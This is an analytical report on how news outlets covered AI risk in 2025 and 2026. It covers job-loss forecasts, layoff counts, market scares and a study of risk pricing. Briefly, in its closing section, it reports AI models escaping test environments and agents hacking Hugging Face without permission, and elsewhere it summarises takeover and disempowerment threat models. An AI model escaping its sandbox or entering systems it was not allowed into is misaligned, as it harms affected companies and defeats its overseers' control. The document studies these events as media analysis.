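Neither point appeared in the follow-up stories. Morris (2025) repeated the figures for Fortune the same day in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, and used "doomsday scenario" to mean unemployment. CNN interviewed Amodei a day later. Duffy calculated in *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment* that the jobless rate might grow fivefold. Her colleague Maruf chose four points for *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*, all of them about work or how fast AI was improving. A *New York Times* column, which Malaysia's The Star reprinted as *For some recent graduates in the US, the AI job apocalypse may already be here* (2025), cited nothing from Amodei except the forecast.

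Some outlets also overstated the forecast. CNN (2025) changed half of entry-level white-collar jobs to "all" of them in a video title. ABC News' *AI risks 'broken' career ladder for college graduates, some experts say* (2025) applied the forecast to half of all US entry-level jobs, which would include those of trainees in kitchens and on building sites.

Amodei had set out to discuss jobs, so it would be unfair to say that reporters cut catastrophic risk from his message. His next big warning covered both subjects, which makes it a better test of what reporters leave out.

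### Five dangers in one essay

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published an essay of about 20,000 words. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, every one of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five things to worry about:

1. The country could have hostile aims of its own.
2. Terrorists could use its people to kill on a huge scale.
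3. A dictator or a company could use it to seize power.
4. It could be peaceful and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
5. The speed of change could destabilise society in ways that nobody foresees.

Amodei classes the first three risks as security risks, and he turns to the economy only after asking the reader to set them aside or assume they are solved. He therefore treats job loss as a separate problem with its own defences, though he attributes it to the same cause as the catastrophic risks.

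The headlines changed along with his subject:

| Outlet | Date | Subject of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | 28 May 2025 | A "white-collar bloodbath" |
| Fortune | 28 May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
| CNN | 29 May 2025 | Mass unemployment |
| Axios | 26 January 2026 | A "warning to the world" |
| Fortune | 27 January 2026 | How AI "will test" humanity |

Five headlines from three outlets can illustrate a pattern, but they are too few to measure one. In these cases, editors led with jobs when Amodei talked about jobs, and with the fate of civilisation when he wrote about that. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

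Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) opens with damage to civilisation, but its later list of Amodei's specific warnings puts "massive job loss" first, ahead of terrorism and dictatorship. The quotation under the job-loss heading comes from a footnote.

In another footnote, Amodei comes close to the audience hypothesis. He thinks the public is right to worry about losing jobs to AI but wrong to worry about its water use. He hopes the backlash can lead to a consensus on dealing with AI's risks, but adds that it has not yet changed policy. Near the end of the essay, he describes how job losses could instead make people so angry that societies have to face AI's other dangers amid civil unrest.

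### Has the forecast come true?

By late 2026 the overall US job market showed little sign of mass job losses. Unemployment was 4 percent in November, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). Weekly first-time claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, though Thanksgiving lowered the figure somewhat.

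One of the clearest denials came from Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, who wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet* that McCrory also did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

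The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues revised in August 2026. They used records from ADP, a payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by 10 percent in the rest. That left the exposed group 19 percent behind, up from 13 percent a year earlier. The Indian Express reported this gap as a fall in its headline, *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026), although the article gives the correct figures. Across all ages, the economists found little or no difference between exposed and unexposed jobs.

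They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It persists when they leave out technology companies and computing jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which weakens two rival explanations. But according to a Greek summary, InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

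By contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even when it included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both results can be right, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but now manages a restaurant is absent from an exposed occupation without being unemployed.

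French data also suggest that employers are cutting back on hiring newcomers more than they are dismissing staff. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms.

None of this refutes Amodei yet, because his five-year forecast runs until May 2030. But the fastest version of it, in which the damage would have come within a year, has failed. He has also been inconsistent about whether AI is already affecting jobs. In September 2025 he said that AI was already replacing them, according to Delouya's CNN article *AI CEO says technology 'moving very quickly,' could soon replace more jobs*. Four months later, he agreed in his essay that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

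In May 2026 he seemed to soften the forecast. Speaking beside the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he cited the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of something as it becomes cheaper to produce. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he said, the worker can concentrate on the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive. Whether everyone then keeps their job depends on demand. A law firm would still need all its lawyers if customers wanted ten times as much legal advice, but only a fifth of them if customers wanted twice as much.

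Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, offered two explanations for the new tone. Amodei might have changed his mind, or the old message might have become too damaging for a company that was fighting the Pentagon in court. But the January essay uses the same arithmetic to describe a middle stage in the history of farming, before machines took over nearly all the work, and Amodei bets "pretty strongly" against AI following the same path. He gives four reasons: AI is improving faster than earlier technologies, it covers most kinds of mental work at once, it threatens less able workers first, and developers quickly fix its weaknesses. By June he was again talking about lasting job loss.

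Amodei thinks AI could surpass everyone within one or two years, while employers take up to five years to reorganise around it. If he is right, an AI system able to help build a biological weapon could exist well before unemployment rises, and people who wait for mass layoffs as a sign that AI has become dangerous may wait too long.

### Counting layoffs blamed on AI

Every month, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a count of job cuts that US employers have announced, sorted by the reason they give. It provides a regular news peg for stories about AI and jobs. The figures for January to November come from ConsumerAffairs' *Here’s why it’s so hard to find a job* (2025) and, for this year, from *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German summary of Challenger's December report:

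| January to November | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |

Job cuts that employers blamed on AI rose 2.6-fold, and their share of all cuts rose more than fourfold because employers also announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. The number blamed on AI is still small for the US economy. Over eleven months, it was lower than the 181,000 people who filed new claims for unemployment benefits in one unusually quiet week.

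AI was the leading reason employers gave for job cuts in March, April and May, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026). In May they attributed a record 38,579 cuts to it. Employers then rarely cited AI for three months, and by October economic conditions had overtaken it as the main reason for the year. Cuts attributed to AI rose again in November, to 20,992. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm pointed out in Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71% e atingem maior nível para* (2026) that insurers and consumer goods makers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

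Challenger counts planned cuts, including any that employers never carry out. Employers supply the reasons themselves, and "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". Sam Altman of OpenAI has complained of such "AI washing". Some companies also dismiss staff to pay for AI that does not do those people's work. In CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026), Challenger said that the money that used to pay for a job goes to AI, whether or not AI takes over the job.

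Challenger's count can also be too low because it covers only announced job cuts. If a bank takes on 50 trainees instead of 200, the 150 missing places are not included. The Stanford economists attribute the gap among young workers mainly to this kind of reduced hiring.

### Is the jobs warning a sales pitch?

Critics were suspicious of the warning from the start. CNN's senior business writer called it "part of the AI hype machine" and objected that Amodei had cited no research for his 50 percent figure, according to Slashdot's *CNN Challenges Claim AI Will Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs*. His January essay gives reasons to expect severe disruption, but it still doesn't show how he arrived at that figure.

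Tracey Follows, who runs the forecasting firm Futuremade, told Duffy that the message was partly truthful and partly a way to manage Anthropic's reputation. If unemployment did reach 20 percent, the company could say it had warned everyone.

In April 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson went further in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, arguing that fear sells AI and that admitting a product's faults makes the seller look honest. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. She also cited a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States and Europe, in which 90 percent of businesses had seen no effect of AI on employment in three years.

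The charge fits warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction. An employer who hears that Claude can do a junior analyst's work has a reason to buy it, but a warning that AI might kill people gives customers a less obvious reason to subscribe.

Amodei tells people who accuse him of hype to ask themselves, "what if they're right?" He also points out that a tax on AI companies would be against his own financial interest, although a tax of 3 percent of revenue would cost Anthropic much less than a halt to development. A better defence is that a seller's motive doesn't make a claim false. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Duffy that AI will probably be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones, so past recoveries may be a poor guide. The essay by McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also suggests that the company wasn't only trying to frighten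 people into buying its products.

Olson also claimed that the industry now preferred to warn about job loss and cyberattacks instead of extinction. Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, she wrote, but such talk had become "passe". Her evidence about Amodei was his January warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. But the essay he published that month puts three kinds of catastrophe ahead of the economy and describes ways in which an AI system might decide to exterminate humanity. Amodei had added a warning about jobs without dropping the others, and Olson cited only the part that fitted her argument. Five months after her column, extinction warnings led the news again.

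Conor Smyth, who writes for the media watchdog FAIR, argues in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss* that reporters have exaggerated AI's effect on graduates. He blames weak hiring on the Trump administration's policies, and thinks job stories have drawn attention away from those policies rather than from the risk of extinction.

### How job loss could lead to loss of control

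Amodei's remark about democracy and economic leverage has a fuller version in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but a larger part may be that neither firms nor states can manage without human work.
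2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most tasks. Firms that keep their human workers and managers lose business to firms that don't.
3. Wages shrink, and with them people's power as customers. Labour has received around 60 percent of US national output for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. As both shares fall, firms have less reason to make what people need.
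4. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, not from workers. They then have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, much like governments that live on oil revenue.
5. AI also takes over work in offices, courts, police forces and armies. Officials and soldiers can no longer restrain a government by refusing orders, and protest becomes easier to suppress.
6. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that have grown rich from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of more of it, for example.
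7. Eventually people can't influence important decisions, and AI-run businesses may outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

A cup of coffee illustrates the first three steps. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because the customer has money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If nobody wants her work, those suppliers have no reason to keep bringing her coffee.

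Grace's argument that unemployment and extinction are often the same danger involves AI agents whose goals differ from people's. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that requires only AI systems that do what their owners ask and owners who want to stay in business. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this scenario into a flowchart in which the spread of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to survive. If this is right, a reporter covering layoffs may be describing the early part of a catastrophe, whether or not the article mentions one.

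But Amodei's forecast covers only the beginning of that path. With unemployment at 20 percent, four workers in five would still have jobs, pay taxes, buy things and be able to strike. The argument depends on AI replacing nearly everyone, and on people failing to stop it before that happens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the second assumption. He objects that such scenarios show society sliding into disaster without serious opposition, and that they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. People respond to what they think is coming, he argues, so the expectation of powerful AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives. News about job losses could help start that resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but doubt it would be enough, since a country that limited AI could fall behind one that didn't.

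### Money for workers, the same AI models

Even if job loss can lead to catastrophe, a government can compensate people who lose their jobs without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose an AI company earns $100 billion and pays Amodei's token tax, and the government sends the resulting $3 billion to clerks who have lost their jobs. The clerks are better off, but the company can train its next model as before. The payments would not stop that model from helping a terrorist make a virus or from resisting shutdown.

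Retraining has the same limit, because it works only while there are jobs that AI can't do. Amodei describes taxes, philanthropy and his other economic measures as ways to "buy time". For the security risks, he proposes different measures, including export controls on advanced chips and legal limits on government surveillance.

Income support could worsen the kind of catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues describe. People who live on government payments instead of wages no longer finance the state, and the state gains power over them because it can cut the payments. A generous programme might end poverty among the unemployed but take away much of their remaining influence. Kulveit and colleagues favour taxing AI revenue, but they would use some of the money to keep people working in important sectors. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets.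 They expect such limits to be stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

Safety tests on individual models would not solve their problem either, because every model could pass and still put people out of work.

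## August 2025 and February 2026: AI as a stock market story

Investors can lose money by expecting too much or too little of AI. In August 2025, talk of a bubble followed a report that companies were getting no return on their AI projects. In February 2026, investors sold shares in companies that they thought AI might replace. Journalists covered both scares as market news, but only the second was based on a belief shared by people who warn of catastrophe, that AI will become very capable.

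### The 95 percent figure

Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, released the report in July 2025. The researchers found that companies had spent $30 billion to $40 billion on generative AI and that 95 percent of organisations saw no return, according to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), published in Fortune on 18 August, instead said that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots were "failing".

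The share of pilots that fail can differ greatly from the share of organisations that get no return. If 20 companies each run five pilots and one pilot at each company pays off, 80 percent of the pilots have failed, but every company has had a return. The NANDA researchers also defined success as a measurable effect on profit. A pilot that saved staff an hour a day would not qualify unless the company turned that hour into higher sales or lower costs.

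The same report contains evidence that people found AI useful. Fortune (2025) reported that workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without approval, while only 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions. The Law Gazette picked out a corporate lawyer whose organisation had made a bad investment in a $50,000 contract-analysis tool, and who preferred a $20-a-month AI product.

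Share prices fell too, and on 19 August the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost about 1.5 percent. It is hard to say how much the report contributed, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were also waiting for a speech that week by the head of the US central bank.

The argument for a bubble is that investors have paid for profits AI companies expect to make later, and those profits depend on customers who keep paying. If customers get nothing back, they will cancel and the shares will fall. People who blame customers' weak returns on the technology itself, as part of the American left does, have little reason to fear a later model. But returns could also be weak because managers bought the wrong tools. A crash might reduce the risk of catastrophe, since companies with less money would train fewer large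 models. People who fear catastrophe could therefore hope the bubble story is true, even though it makes their warnings harder to believe.

### A crash caused by AI that works

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028. James Van Geelen, the firm's founder, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. Brady (2026) summed up its premise as AI that is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". The crisis in Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) develops roughly like this:

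1. AI agents make business software cheap to copy, so suppliers have to cut their prices. Their customers also employ fewer people and need fewer licences.
2. Companies under threat lay off staff and spend the savings on AI, which makes further layoffs possible.
3. Shopping agents compare every price and look for ways around card fees. This ruins businesses that depend on habit, such as delivery apps and insurers whose customers renew without checking.
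4. Professionals who lose their jobs spend less, and many move into lower-paid work, where they push down wages. Because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4 percent.
5. Software companies default on their loans. Life insurers have invested in many of those loans, so the losses threaten household savings. Lenders also begin to worry about the $13 trillion mortgage market.
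6. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38 percent below its peak.

In an ordinary recession, companies cut their investment and the boom that caused the recession ends. That might not happen with AI, because falling sales give companies a reason to automate more. In Citrini's example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, but its AI budget has quadrupled.

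The scenario's weak point is what happens to the $15 million saved. The company could pay it to shareholders, invest it or lower its prices, and each of these would leave somebody with more money. For the economy to collapse, the people who gain must spend far less than the workers who lose, and governments and central banks must fail to make up the difference. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the firm blamed the scare on ignorance of macroeconomics. Low unemployment in late 2026 doesn't refute the scenario, because Citrini expected the headline rate to stay low until 2027.

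By 2028, the AI agents in the memo are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". Many people who fear losing control of AI start from the same premise. But Citrini's agents keep shopping and writing code for their owners, and the harm comes from lost income. Citrini writes in the preface that the memo is not "AI doomer fan-fiction". One line describes the agents looking for "bigger paperclips", an allusion to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity, but the line introduces a passage about card fees.

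### What moved shares on 23 February

On the Monday after the memo, the Dow Jones fell 821.91 points, or 1.7 percent, the S&P 500 fell 1.0 percent and the Nasdaq fell 1.1 percent, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, called this "free fall", a strong term for a drop of that size, but added that trade policy had played a role.

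President Trump had said on Saturday that he would set new temporary tariffs at 15 percent instead of 10. Before trading began in New York, *Stocks sell off as traders wake up* (Edwards, 2026) attributed falling prices in Asia and Europe to tariffs. S&P 500 futures were then down only 0.22 percent, so most of the fall came later, but the timing doesn't show why traders sold. The full headline of Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* mentioned both AI and tariffs.

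Individual share prices are more informative. *Stock Market Update*, a running market report, showed American Express down about 7.6 percent. Tariffs are taxes on imports, so they don't directly explain that drop. Citrini had described American Express as the card company that AI would hit hardest. The investment firms KKR and Blackstone, which also appear in the memo, were down 8.2 and 7.1 percent, but both had been under pressure since the week before, when the *Financial Times* reported that a similar firm, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals. The security company CrowdStrike fell 9.8 percent, and PBS linked falls across its industry to a new Anthropic tool that looks for vulnerabilities in code.

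The fear also predated the memo. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traced the run of falls to 30 January, when Anthropic released add-ons for sales, marketing and project management. On 11 February, Citrini (2026) wrote of software companies that "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them". The next day, ten days before the memo, the S&P 500 dropped 1.6 percent over similar worries, Fortune (2026) reported.

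The memo probably deepened the fall in some of the named companies' shares, but reporters could not tell by how much. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was suitably careful, saying that the dip may have been "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Economists could estimate the effect more accurately by comparing the named companies with similar ones that Citrini left out. Any effect on the market as a whole was modest. The S&P 500 ended February down 0.9 percent, and shares in utilities, whose customers include data centres, gained 9.9 percent, according to S&P Global (2026).

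### Opposite beliefs in one category

A content analysis with a single economic category would put the August and February stories together:

| Headline | Source | What investors fear |
|---|---|---|
| "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing" | Estrada | AI earns too little |
| "MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail" | Virtualization Review | AI earns too little |
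| "Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears and revived tariff angst" | Reuters | AI replaces workers and products |
| "The Dow Dropped 800 Points. Was a Viral Doomsday AI Report to Blame?" | Small | AI replaces workers and products |

The February stories, for example, fit easily in Allaham and colleagues' economic category, and the August ones fit if wasted investment counts as harm. The total would then rise by four, although the August and February headlines lead readers to opposite conclusions. A keyword search could also wrongly count "doomsday" as a sign of the catastrophic-risk frame, when Small was writing about share prices.

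The two beliefs can appear in one article. PBS reported on 23 February that investors were selling shares in software companies because AI might take those companies' customers, and that they also worried about how much Alphabet and Amazon were spending on Nvidia's chips. These worries are compatible, since AI could ruin software companies without making enough money for the firms that bought the chips. But they make it hard to say what readers learn about AI's abilities from market coverage.

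### Matt Shumer's essay

Earlier in February, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer had published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay that drew tens of millions of views on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people realised how much Covid was about to change their lives. He wrote that AI could already do the technical part of his job, and that lawyers, accountants and other office workers should expect the same. He repeated Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and advised readers to practise with the best AI tools and build up savings.

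Near the end, Shumer turned to wider dangers. He borrowed Amodei's image of a new country of 50 million geniuses, and mentioned AI that its makers can't control and AI that helps people create biological weapons. He moved from jobs to catastrophe, the order that the audience hypothesis favours. But he gave far more space to work, as did much of the coverage, in which people argued about whether AI could do so many office jobs. His practical advice was also about careers and money.

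The essay would be hard to classify. Researchers who label each text by its main subject would put it under job displacement, while those who record every harm a text mentions would count it under both job displacement and catastrophic risk.

### What productivity stories leave open

The NANDA report suggests that AI has brought companies few gains. In Citrini's scenario, by contrast, US productivity (output per hour of work) grows at rates not seen since the 1950s, and this boom is part of the crisis. Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the wider economy.

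Suppose AI halves the time two accountants need for their work. If they spend the spare hours on email, their firm produces the same output in the same paid hours, and measured productivity doesn't change. Productivity doubles if the firm finds twice as many clients, but it also doubles if the firm keeps the same clients and dismisses one accountant. That dismissal may be the start of the spiral that Citrini describes, but the productivity figure alone doesn't show whether the firm grew or laid someone off.

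Economists who cite the productivity paradox expect companies to take years to reorganise around a new technology. The NANDA finding about personal chatbots fits this view, since workers had adopted AI faster than their employers. The finding could also mean that chatbots help with small tasks and little else.

Either way, productivity is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. It partly reflects how well thousands of firms use AI on average. A single advanced model in one laboratory could help someone make a weapon, or escape its developers' control, without visibly affecting national output.

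### Do investors demand a reward for AI risk?

A paper from September 2026 examines whether different kinds of AI risk affect share prices. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used articles from *The Wall Street Journal*:

1. Out of 387,051 articles from 2016 to 2025, Shen kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a word such as "threat", "worry" or "doubt".
2. Software grouped words that often occur together into 18 topics. Shen reviewed 20 articles from each and dropped four topics because fewer than five of their articles discussed harm from AI.
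3. Other software matched the remaining 14 topics to the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Allaham and colleagues used in their second study.
4. Shen calculated a daily news score for each domain, then estimated how strongly each company's shares responded when the score was unexpectedly high. This response is the share's beta.
5. Shen checked whether shares with high betas later earned more than shares with low ones. If they did, investors may have been demanding a reward for holding them.

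The daily score for a domain is

$$F_{g,t} = \sum_d \sum_k \theta_{d,k}\, p_{k,g}$$

where $\theta_{d,k}$ is the proportion of article $d$ that belongs to topic $k$, and $p_{k,g}$ is the proportion of topic $k$ that the software matched to domain $g$. The sum covers all the articles published on day $t$. For instance, the software matched 36 percent of a topic about politics to misinformation. An article half about that topic would add 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.18, to the day's misinformation score.

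Shen found a reliable effect for misinformation, but not for privacy and security, malicious use, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. The fifth of shares with the highest betas for misinformation earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month (6 to 7 percent a year) more than the fifth with the lowest, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

The "misinformation" score is misleadingly named. It came entirely from the topic about politics, and it peaked around events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order. Shen interprets a high score as a sign that companies have a clearer idea of the rules they will face. The result is also weaker than it appears, because the difference in returns before the adjustment was small enough to be due to chance. The gap in betas between the top and bottom groups also shrank from 0.092 to 0.004 in the month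 after Shen sorted the shares, so most of the measured sensitivity did not last.

Investors may still react to job losses, despite the lack of a result for the socioeconomic harm score. That score combined ten topics, including layoffs, chip sales and the electricity use of data centres. News of automation could also help one company and hurt another, so the effects could cancel out.

Shen did not test extinction risk. It would belong to the domain of AI safety, but the software matched none of the 14 topics to that domain. The sample of *Journal* articles did include stories about extinction, such as one headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". The software probably placed them in a topic about AI models and researchers, which it divided between malicious use and privacy. Its labels may be unreliable, since it also matched a topic dominated by the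 words "student", "school" and "fund" entirely to malicious use.

### Why share prices say little about extinction

Better labels would not solve the deeper problem that nobody can collect on an investment after human extinction. Imagine an investor choosing between a share that she expects to be worth $120 in a year and a bond that will pay $105. If she comes to believe there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by then, the expected payments fall to $108 and $94.50. The share's expected payment is still about 14 percent higher than the bond's, so she has no reason to switch. She can't profit by betting on a crash either, because nobody would be left to pay her if she were right.

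Fear of extinction could still affect markets if it made people save less. Interest rates would then rise, and share prices might fall. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so a rise in interest rates could mean that investors expect either disaster or a boom.

Unlike extinction, a catastrophe with survivors gives investors a reason to care about the risk beforehand. If AI helped someone start a pandemic that killed millions, the survivors would still have pensions and insurance claims. Investors also have a reason to care about laws meant to prevent extinction, because a ban on training larger models would hurt chipmakers even if the danger was imaginary. One peak in Shen's misinformation score coincided with the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the British AI Safety Summit in 2023. Extinction warnings can therefore become financial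 news when they lead to regulation, but the share prices in those stories reflect what investors expect governments to do and provide very little evidence of how likely extinction is.

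## September 2026: extinction warnings lead the news

For part of September 2026, warnings of human extinction led American newscasts, and people worried about jobs complained that their concerns were being neglected. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments or entered real computer systems without permission. In the most notorious case, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

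### From a resignation to the White House

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* highlighted his most widely repeated claim, that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

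Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Both men said existing models could not kill everyone. Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

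Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The next day, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's estimate, and he called it "not unreasonable".

On 12 September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for a slowdown in AI development. Altman also postponed OpenAI's initial public offering until 2027, according to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. Amodei made his case in a 3,800-word essay. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but the chance of things going wrong was not so high. His remarks appear in *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva.

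On Monday 14 September, NBC's breakfast show *Today* opened with the words "Doomsday warning!" Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, called AI the "consensus top story" of the three big networks' newscasts that evening. In posts that day, President Trump called appeals for caution a "hoax" and a "scam". He grouped people who fear AI with people who object to data centres in their neighbourhoods, and said both had been wrong about climate change.

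Coverage then turned to Trump's reply. ABC's David Muir began the 15 September broadcast with the president rejecting "new and dire warnings about AI", a passage that Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) quotes with disapproval. Muir also mistakenly credited the 10 percent estimate to "a former AI researcher". It came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, which was one of the more unusual things about the warning.

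At the end of the month, Trump met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. On 30 September ABC and CBS were still running worried reports, this time about the lack of government rules. Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, called their coverage a meltdown.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's claims were not new. The science writer Philip Ball points out in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Hinton, who is far better known than Coxon, had been warning of the same danger since 2023. In March 2026 the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released a documentary on AI risk. He told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article that the Hindustan Times republished, that he had expected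 it to have a bigger impact.

Part of what had changed by September was the evidence. The *Journal*'s profile of Coxon, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, describes him as having "lit a match to a growing pile of concerning developments". Before the summer, reporters had to illustrate loss of control with a thought experiment or a laboratory test, but after the Hugging Face attack they could describe something that had happened to a real company. Consultants at Engagious had found a similar effect in August, when conservatives who dismissed warnings from AI executives took the incident seriously.

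Coxon was also hard to dismiss as a salesman. Anthropic staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. Critics could say that frightening talk from Altman and Amodei advertised their products, but Coxon had given up a financial interest in the company he was talking about. That makes him a more believable witness to what his colleagues think, though they could still be wrong. Ball complains that journalists hardly looked into whether they were, because they assumed that people who make the technology must know best. People who work on pretraining learn how quickly models improve, but not whether a future model would want to kill people or be able to.

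Editors also had a series of events to cover. A book or film gives them one reason to run a story, in the week it comes out, but Coxon's resignation led to Hubinger's estimate, the calls for a slowdown, the president's posts and the White House meeting. Each justified a new story, and several brought in reporters who don't normally cover AI. Once Trump had contradicted the heads of three AI companies (Elon Musk had joined the other two), political correspondents could cover a quarrel between famous people seven weeks before the midterm elections.

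Some extinction stories brought economic stories with them, much as Gulf war news raised concern about the recession in Zhu's study. Altman's decision on the share sale was financial news, and AI shares fell during the week of the warnings. The *Journal* found companies treating the subject as an ordinary risk. Erez Kaminski, whose firm sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, said about half of his customers had raised anxieties about AI in calls that week.

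The *Journal*'s reporters also say the public was already annoyed after months of objecting to surveillance cameras and data centres, with worries about job loss "in the background", and that the resignation intensified this discontent. If that is right, it supports the audience hypothesis, because economic worry would have helped prepare people for the larger fear. But the article's evidence is anecdotal. Two parents stopped Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on, and a Miami pastor took questions about AI at Bible study. Nobody in the article says that fear of losing a job made them listen to Coxon.

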